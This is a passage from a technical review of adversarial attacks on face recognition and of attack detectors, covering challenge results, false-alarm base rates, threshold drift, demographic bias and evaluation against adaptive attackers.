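The test was also more demanding because its photographs came from a different source than the training images, which makes it useful for studying thresholds. It is now less useful as a blind test, since the organisers have published the attacks' names along with their data and software.

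### What the attacks did to recognition

A separate track tested face matchers against the same attacks. Team-Roma blurred each photograph slightly, then matched it with FaceNet. Gradient Ascent first cleaned each photograph with an image-restoration network. SaeidUCC trained its matcher on attacked images. The table gives each system's equal error rate on clean pairs and the share of attacks that succeeded. It leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry, which did about as well as its first.

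| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs, error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Grid occlusion, evasion | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Most significant bit, evasion | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| PI-FGSM, evasion | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| SI-FGSM, evasion | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

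Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion did more damage than impersonation for every team. Their overall comparison is uneven because they used the two crude corruptions only for evasion, so it is fairer to compare the two aims using the same method. On that comparison, evasion still succeeded about twice as often as impersonation for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent. Impersonation succeeded slightly more often for SaeidUCC, but that system made so many errors on clean pairs that its results are weak evidence about either aim.

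Bit changes defeated the matchers in at least 82% of attempts, but the best detectors caught them almost perfectly, so a detector can make up for the matchers' weakness against this attack. Grids are a bigger problem because they evaded the matchers more than half the time and were also the hardest attack to detect.

### When attacks are rare

The published F1 scores imply that the detection test had about 1.9 clean images for every attack. An attack on a working system is probably much rarer. Suppose a system handles one million attempts a day, 100 of which are attacks. If p is the share of attempts that are attacks, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

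share of alarms that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

For BioLab-0, p is 0.0001, c is 0.9981 and f is 0.0347, which gives 0.0029. The table shows what each detector would do in a day if its error rates stayed the same.

| Entry | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 99.8 | 34,700 | 0.3% |
| BioLab-1 | 99.8 | 169,800 | 0.06% |
| Team-Roma | 91.3 | 4,300 | 2% |
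| Polish Samurai | 99.5 | 152,100 | 0.07% |

In the challenge, about 94% of BioLab-0's alarms were real attacks. At this attack rate, a reviewer of its alarms would have to check nearly 350 honest users for every attacker. Team-Roma would also rank above BioLab-0, with an F1 score of 0.04 against 0.006, although BioLab-0 scored higher in the challenge.

Better detectors have the same problem. Deb and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% for FaceGuard. At that rate, it would still raise about 3,100 false alarms a day, and only about 3% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches nearly every attack needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, an operator would need to test it on at least 30,000 independent clean images without a single false alarm.

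BioLab-0's false-alarm rate is about 35 times the usual research setting for face matchers, one false match in 1,000, and 35,000 times the one in a million used in US government tests. The rates are not quite comparable, because a false match can happen only when someone is compared with another person's record, while a false alarm can happen to any honest user at every attempt.

It makes more sense to compare a detector's false alarms with the matcher's own refusals of genuine users. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), a matcher with a false match rate of 0.1% refused only 0.028% of genuine pairs. Adding a detector that rejects 3.47% of clean images would multiply the refusals by about 125. At a false match rate of 0.001%, the same matcher refused 6.3% of genuine pairs, and the detector would raise the total to about 9.5% if the two kinds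 of error were independent. The detector would therefore cause nearly all the refusals at the looser matcher setting, but only about a third at the stricter one.

### Why a threshold stops working

A detector's scores depend on the attack, but they can also change with the photograph's sharpness, compression and lighting. Suppose clean images from one camera score 1 on average, attacked images score 6 on average, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With the alarm threshold at 3, the detector flags 2.3% of clean images and misses 0.1% of attacks.

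The operator then buys new cameras, which raise every score by 1. At the same threshold, the detector flags 15.9% of clean images. If the new cameras had lowered every score by 1 instead, the detector would miss 2.3% of attacks. The AUC is about 0.9998 in all three cases, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

Something like this probably happened to BioLab-1 and Polish Samurai. Both ranked the test images very well but flagged 17% and 15% of the clean ones. BioLab-1's threshold was wrong for these photographs. Its AUC was 0.9992, so another threshold would have flagged 3.47% of clean images and missed at most 2.3% of attacks (the area above the curve is 0.0008, and 0.0008/0.0347 is 0.023).

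Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2022), in *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing*, ran into this problem with a detector for printed photographs and replayed videos. They trained a network to reconstruct genuine faces and used the reconstruction error as its score. When they trained it on one dataset, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was 0.015 on that dataset and 0.031 on another. They concluded that neither dataset's threshold worked on the other.

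Kim and colleagues report a more extreme case from their work on detecting noise aimed at deepfake detectors. They measured how far each image's features lay from those of known classes at five depths of a network. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, the combined score reached an AUC of 1.000. They then recalculated the reference statistics on the full collection, which included a test set of 24,404 images. Typical distances grew nearly sevenfold, and the old decision rule caught none of the 1,002 attacked images they had made themselves. Five attempted repairs recovered at most 4.4% of the attacks. The AUC was still 1.000 in cross-validation, which fits a new decision rule each time.

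AUC is also a poor measure of how well a detector works at the very low false-alarm rates that a busy system needs. A detector could miss every attack at all false-alarm rates below 0.05% and still have an AUC of 0.9995. BioLab-0 is unlikely to be that bad, but its AUC is consistent with it. Even at 0.05%, a system with a million attempts a day, 100 of them attacks, would raise 500 false alarms a day. The AUCs also don't show whether BioLab-0 would beat Team-Roma at Team-Roma's false-alarm rate of 0.43%. BioLab-0's AUC implies only that it would miss at most about 12% of attacks there, while Team-Roma missed 8.73%. Developers should report the missed-attack rate at several low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1% and 0.01%.

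### Choosing a threshold from costs

An operator can compare thresholds by their expected cost per attempt:

cost = p × m × (cost of a missed attack) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

where m is the missed-attack rate and p and f are as before. The best threshold has the lowest total.

Based on the challenge results, if 100 of a million daily attempts were attacks, replacing Team-Roma's detector with BioLab-0 would catch about 8.5 more attacks a day and raise about 30,400 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about 3,600 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs the bank $2 in staff time and lost customers, a missed attack would have to cost more than about $7,100. Almost no operator would want to replace BioLab-0 with BioLab-1, which would catch one more attack every month or so but raise roughly 135,000 more false alarms every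 day.

The cost of a missed attack should be an average over all attacks, including those that the matcher would stop anyway. If only one attack in five would have fooled the matcher, each successful one has to cost five times as much, or about $35,500, before switching to BioLab-0 saves money. The cost of a false alarm depends on the response, since locking an account or calling a police officer costs more than asking somebody to take another selfie. An operator might therefore set a low threshold for requesting a new photograph and a much higher one for starting an investigation.

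Nobody knows the missed-attack rate for an attack that hasn't appeared yet, so it makes sense to start with the false-alarm rate, which is easier to control. The operator collects clean photographs from its own cameras, cropped and compressed as in normal use, and decides how many false alarms a day it can handle. To flag 0.1% of clean images, it sets the threshold so that 10 of 10,000 such photographs score above it. With only ten false alarms to count, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, so a larger collection is better. The operator can then test as many kinds of attack as possible at this threshold and decide whether the detector catches enough of them to be worth running.

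Afterwards, the operator should keep monitoring the number of alarms. When more than 97% of alarms are false, the total is almost a direct measurement of the false-alarm rate. If attacks doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the daily alarms from Team-Roma's detector would rise only from about 4,390 to 4,480, which is hard to notice. If alarms doubled in the week after an app update, a change in the photographs would be a more likely cause than an increase in attacks. Separate thresholds for different cameras can help with such changes, but an attacker who can choose the camera will choose the one with the most lenient threshold.

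### Whose photographs get flagged

Some users are more likely than others to trigger false alarms. If BioLab-0 reacts to somebody's glasses or cheap phone, it may flag a second selfie too. If false alarms were random, a person flagged once would have a 3.47% chance of being flagged again, and a second selfie would solve most cases.

Heavy compression is the best-documented cause of false alarms. When Kim and colleagues sorted about 6,000 photographs by estimated JPEG quality, the most compressed fifth accounted for 58% of their crop-based detector's false alarms.

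FaceGuard's false alarms on faces at extreme angles suggest that head angle matters too. A defence that removes adversarial noise, described in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), also failed on turned heads and on a partly covered face. The paper attributes the failures on turned heads to training data made up mostly of frontal faces. These were failures to repair attacked images, not false alarms, but a detector trained on the same photographs could raise false alarms on turned heads for the same reason.

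The evidence on lighting and glasses comes from spoof detection. In *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021), most of the genuine faces that the detector flagged in one dataset had uneven lighting, which resembles the bright patches on a printed photograph or a screen. Glasses may also have contributed, according to the paper. There is less evidence on ordinary makeup, but a detector trained to find painted eye shadow could plausibly flag people wearing everyday makeup.

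Researchers could easily check some of this. CelebA, which the challenge used for training, has labels for glasses, hats and heavy makeup, so a developer can count false alarms for each. But *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) notes that most public spoof datasets have no labels for demographic group or appearance, which makes it impossible to assess whether a detector treats people equally.

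Neither the challenge nor Deb and colleagues reported false-alarm rates by demographic group. The nearest evidence again concerns spoof detectors. In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) trained two networks on African and East Asian faces, then tested them on Central Asian faces as well.

| Network | AUC on the Central Asian test | African faces flagged | East Asian faces flagged | Central Asian faces flagged |
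|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.9987 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.9997 | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |

ResNet18 wrongly flagged about one genuine Central Asian face in ten and missed no attacks. At another threshold, both error rates on the same test would have been 1.89%. Much of the unfairness therefore came from a threshold that didn't suit the new group, as can also happen with a new camera. The experiment shows what can happen when training leaves a group out, not that Central Asian faces are harder to judge. The results for the other two groups may look better than they should, because they come from data that the researchers used to check the networks during development.

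A group with a small share of the training data isn't always treated worse. In the experiments by Abduh and Ivrissimtzis, Black people made up 2% of one training set and 7% of the other, yet the average of the two error rates was lowest for them in both cases. As the threshold changed, gaps between several pairs of groups appeared, vanished and then came back. A few genuine African faces had very high scores, so at some high thresholds the detector flagged African faces more often than others. An operator who moves the threshold therefore has to check the groups again. Deepfake detectors have similar problems, and *AI-Face* (2024) found that even those designed for fairness treated minority groups worse.

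Only tests of complete systems show what users experience. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of five commercial products on 3,991 people, run with the US General Services Administration. Participants photographed themselves and their identity cards with their own phones. Four products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One of the five rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often.

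The rejections could come from the photograph, the document check, the spoof detector or the matcher, so we can't tell from the study how much any detector contributed. But rejecting one genuine user in ten is far worse than the best laboratory results for matching alone. The challenge measured its 3.47% on good-quality photographs, and the figure could well be higher for selfies taken at home.

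## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

The attacks in the 2025 challenge either targeted a public ArcFace model or used no model, and none targeted the detectors. A real attacker may know that a detector is running and design an image that fools both the matcher and the detector. Detectors that do well on fixed attacks have often failed against such an adaptive attacker.

### Why fixed attacks say little

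A fixed test set contains existing attacks. An adaptive attacker searches for an image that the detector misses, so rare mistakes matter much more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

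*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers against three kinds of attacker: those who didn't know about the detector, those who knew its design but not its trained weights, and those who knew everything. The attackers who knew everything defeated all ten detectors. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them.

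One detector in that study caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, every attack succeeded, with only about 10% more change to the images on average.

Designers then began to run adaptive tests themselves, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had all tried adaptive attacks, and defeated every one. No single strategy worked on all of them, and the researchers concluded that such tests cannot be automated because each has to fit the particular defence.

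### What a sound evaluation has to state

An evaluation should first state what the attacker knows. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that attackers often have full knowledge, because companies seldom publish their models' parameters. Carlini and colleagues answer this kind of argument with a long-standing rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something that is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as a key. A detector's design doesn't meet those conditions. Brief access to a model can also be enough for an attack, since Kilany and Mahfouz also describe attackers who need the model only while training an image generator.

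The evaluation also has to count an attack as successful only if the altered photograph both fools the matcher and passes the detector. If 300 of 1,000 altered photographs fool the matcher and 200 pass the detector, but only five do both, the detector's missed-attack rate is 20% and the attacker's success rate is 0.5%. Because detectors also get credit for catching attacks that would have failed anyway, *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a detector for classifiers, recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attacks succeed.

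The evaluation also needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because without one the attacker could submit a different genuine photograph. Makeup and glasses need a different kind of limit from faint noise, such as a cap on the area they cover. For a face matcher, the evaluation should also report the match threshold, the alarm threshold, the attacker's aim (evasion or impersonation) and the number of attempts allowed.

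An attack can also fail because the researcher ran it badly. Some defences make a network's gradients uninformative, which is called gradient masking. This stops gradient-based attacks, but images that would fool the network still exist. Carlini and colleagues suggest simple checks for such problems. Attacks should succeed more often as the limit on changes to the image rises, and nearly always once it is very high. If attacks that use no gradients work better than attacks that do, the gradients are probably misleading. For detectors, Carlini and colleagues also ask for the full curve of detection rate against false alarm rate.

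### A detector based on facial features

The best-known case for faces is AmI, a detector from *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018). Faint noise can make a network name the wrong person while the eyes, nose and mouth look the same as before. Tao and colleagues reasoned that the wrong answer must then depend on parts of the network that have little to do with visible features. AmI strengthens the neurons tied to those features, weakens others, and checks whether the network still names the same person. If the answer changes, AmI raises the alarm. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes.)

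To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed no more than the median. They assigned the neurons that met both conditions to the nose. Ten photographs were enough for this step.

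AmI multiplies the value v of each feature neuron by

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β × σ))

where min is the smallest value and σ the standard deviation among the feature neurons in that layer. The setting β controls the strength of the effect. For a neuron two standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.18 at β = 60, the published setting, and 1.48 at β = 5.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, used as a closed-set classifier. AmI caught 94% of images from seven kinds of attack, including patches, printed-style glasses and faint noise, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs. Each test used 100 attacked images, and none of the attacks was designed to evade AmI.

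Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the AmI detector is not robust. The AmI paper stated no limit on pixel changes, so Carlini used one that its authors supplied privately, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 out of 255. Carlini made the attack images using only the face-recognition network, without AmI. For every face, this produced an image that the network misidentified and AmI failed to flag. AmI's detection rate was therefore 0%, lower than its false-alarm rate on clean photographs.

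This 0% is measured per face, not per attempt. Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts per face. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, that chance was about 2.7%, so AmI would have stopped around 97% of single attempts, which is close to the original results. An attacker with a private copy of AmI can make all the attempts unobserved and submit only the image that works. An attacker who makes them on a live system would typically set off about 24 alarms first. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to need far less work.

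The re-evaluation tested only attacks that succeed if the system identifies the face as any wrong person, so it doesn't show how AmI would perform against an attacker who has to impersonate a specific person.

### A later attempt to reproduce the results

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce AmI's detection rates at the published setting. They matched those rates only by choosing a different β for nearly every attack. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different choice of target person.

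| Attack | Caught at β = 60 | Caught after tuning | Tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19%, 40% | 97%, 98% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses | 36%, 44% | 85%, 85% | 19, 16.5 |
| One-step gradient attack | 66% | 91% | 12 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 61% | 90% | 14 |

An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune β to it. Ma and Ye also give no false-alarm rates on clean photographs for the tuned settings, so the table doesn't show how many false alarms come with the extra detections.

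They then ran Carlini's published attack code. At β = 60, AmI missed three images that fooled the network. At β = 5, it caught those three and all 1,320 successful attack images in a larger run. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered images that had not fooled the network, and a detector that flagged over 90% of images at random would also catch most attacks.

This is weak evidence that AmI can withstand Carlini's attack. The images were made before Ma and Ye changed β, and an adaptive attacker would have made new ones after the change. The attack also seems to have gone wrong in their first run, where only 13 of 4,264 images fooled the network. Changing β doesn't affect the original network's outputs, so it can't explain why 1,320 of 6,705 images fooled it in the second run. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and software framework, though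 they based this on at most four images per system.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge a detector's claims without attacking it. The result concerns a classifier that can either name a class or reject the image. This combined system is robust on a clean image x, up to a limit ε, if two conditions hold:

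- It classifies x correctly and doesn't reject it.
- For every image within ε of x, it either gives the right class or rejects the image.

Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to ε/2. If the original system fails these conditions on a share b of images, the new classifier fails on at most that share and is at least as accurate on clean images.

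The proof describes how to build the classifier. Suppose ε is 8 out of 255, and an attacker changes each pixel value of x by at most 4. The new classifier runs the original system on the altered image. If the system outputs a class, the classifier returns it. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches the images within 4 of the altered image until it finds one that the system accepts, and returns that image's class.

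The search must succeed, because the system accepts the clean image x, which lies within 4 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image lies within 4 + 4 = 8 of x, where any answer the system gives is right by assumption.

The same reasoning underlies error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two changes never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

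For a neural network, the search would usually be far too slow to run. The result is still useful because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a much better classifier than anyone has built.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Detection is easier in the sense that it tolerates changes twice as large. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 out of 255, and a system that could reject images had 37% for changes of up to 8 out of 255.

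### Checking published claims

To apply the result, Tramèr adds a detector's false-alarm rate, its missed-attack rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy that the detector's results imply. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56% at its stated limit. The best classifier known to Tramèr reached 10% robust accuracy at half that limit.

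The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a better classifier than any then known. Results for the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to 10 out of 255, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. Results for the LID detector by Ma and colleagues implied at least 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 72% for the best known classifier.

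This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false, but researchers have since broken many of these detectors. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they covered every attack within the limit. Tramèr's check needs error rates at a particular threshold, so it can't be applied to the many results for face recognition detectors that report only an AUC.

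### From classifiers to pairs of faces

Tramèr doesn't discuss face verification, so extending the result to it is an inference. With the enrolled image fixed, a matcher and a detector together label each probe "same person", "different people" or "alarm", which makes them a two-class classifier with the option to reject. The proof doesn't depend on the number of classes, so it should apply to face verification.

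Suppose the combined system at a passport gate is robust to changes of up to 8 out of 255, and a traveller alters a photograph by at most 4 to avoid a match. If the system raises an alarm, a slow matcher can search the images within 4 of the altered photograph for one that causes no alarm. Such an image exists because the original photograph is among them. Every image in the search is within 8 of the original, so the slow matcher correctly returns "same person". For an impersonation, the same search returns "different people".

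The proof applies to each image individually, so the extension holds separately for genuine pairs and for pairs of strangers. This is useful because operators tolerate far fewer false matches than refusals. For example, if impersonation defeats the combined system for at most one pair of strangers in a million at a limit of 8, it defeats the slow matcher for at most one in a million at a limit of 4.

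This check can be applied to FaceGuard. Its detector flagged 0.3% of clean photographs and missed 0.08% of attacks, and ArcFace refused about 0.2% of genuine pairs. If these rates held for every change up to some pixel limit, they would imply a matcher that accepts more than 99% of genuine pairs under any attack at half that limit. The best defence in the same study accepted 77% of attacked genuine pairs. The comparison is rough because that defence faced attacks at full strength, and some of them warped the face instead of adding noise. The gap is still a reason to expect FaceGuard's error rates to rise against an adaptive attacker.

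The extension covers only changes whose size behaves like a distance. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't, because two small stickers in different places don't necessarily combine into another small sticker. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to stickers or glasses. It also doesn't apply to a face generated from scratch, which has no clean original to measure from.

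### Perturbation Forgery's white-box test

Wang and colleagues tested Perturbation Forgery, the detector they trained on varied artificial noise, against attackers with full access to the classifier and the detector. They used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table compares the AUCs from this test with those for the same attacks when they targeted only the classifier. The classifier-only AUCs come from the paper's supplement.

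| Attack | Ignores the detector | Knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps (BIM) | 0.997 | 0.918 |
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.917 |
| DIM | 0.995 | 0.906 |
| Repeated steps with momentum (MIM) | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| AutoAttack (a set of several attacks) | 0.999 | 0.902 |

Wang and colleagues take the average AUC of 0.909 as evidence of robustness, but it means the detector has about a 9% chance of ranking a clean image as more suspicious than an attacked one, up from about 0.3% for attacks not designed to evade it. The loss is probably more serious at a practical threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught about 98% of the attacks not designed to evade it. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.909 would mean catching only about a third at that rate.

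Tramèr's check also suggests that the 98% could not hold against every attack. The rates of missed attacks and false alarms add up to at most 3.4%. If the classifier got no more than about 11% of clean images wrong, the result would imply that a classifier exists with over 85% robust accuracy at a limit of 2 out of 255, which is better than the best one in Tramèr's comparison.

The white-box test may be too easy. It used one fixed balance between fooling the classifier and passing the detector, and Carlini and Wagner found that attacks using the most obvious objective often make a detector look much stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many images did both. The AUC against a well-designed attack could therefore be lower than 0.909.

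Neither the paper nor its supplement has a white-box test on faces. The paper reports AUCs above 0.99 for three "adaptive attacks" on photographs of objects, but those attackers had no access to the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests, a few detectors made attacks somewhat harder on handwritten digits but gave little or no protection on CIFAR-10. Success on small, simple images is therefore a poor guide to larger photographs such as faces.

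### Watching for repeated queries

Some detectors watch the sequence of images a system receives instead of judging each one separately. An attacker who has no access to a model can learn about it by submitting many slightly different images and observing the answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three ways to notice this:

- Account-based detection converts each image into a compact list of numbers and looks for many similar images from one account.
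- Blacklight computes short fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each image and compares them with those of other images.
- Boundary detection flags accounts that submit many images close to the point where the classifier's answer changes.

These methods were designed for classifiers, but the first two need no class labels and could work with a face matcher. For the third, the boundary would be the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.36, a long series of probes scoring between 0.34 and 0.38 would be suspicious. An honest customer with a poor camera might also produce a few such scores, so the operator would have to measure how often that happens.

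Similar images are normal in face recognition, so methods based on similarity may flag harmless sequences such as stills from a security camera, according to the 2026 paper. The same could happen when a gate records several frames of one traveller, or when a customer takes another selfie after a refusal. A bank could reduce these alarms by allowing a few retries before it starts counting them. A limit on attempts would also slow down an attacker who needs dozens.

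Researchers have also published adaptive attacks that get past Blacklight. An adversarial image that transfers from another model may need only one query, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect.
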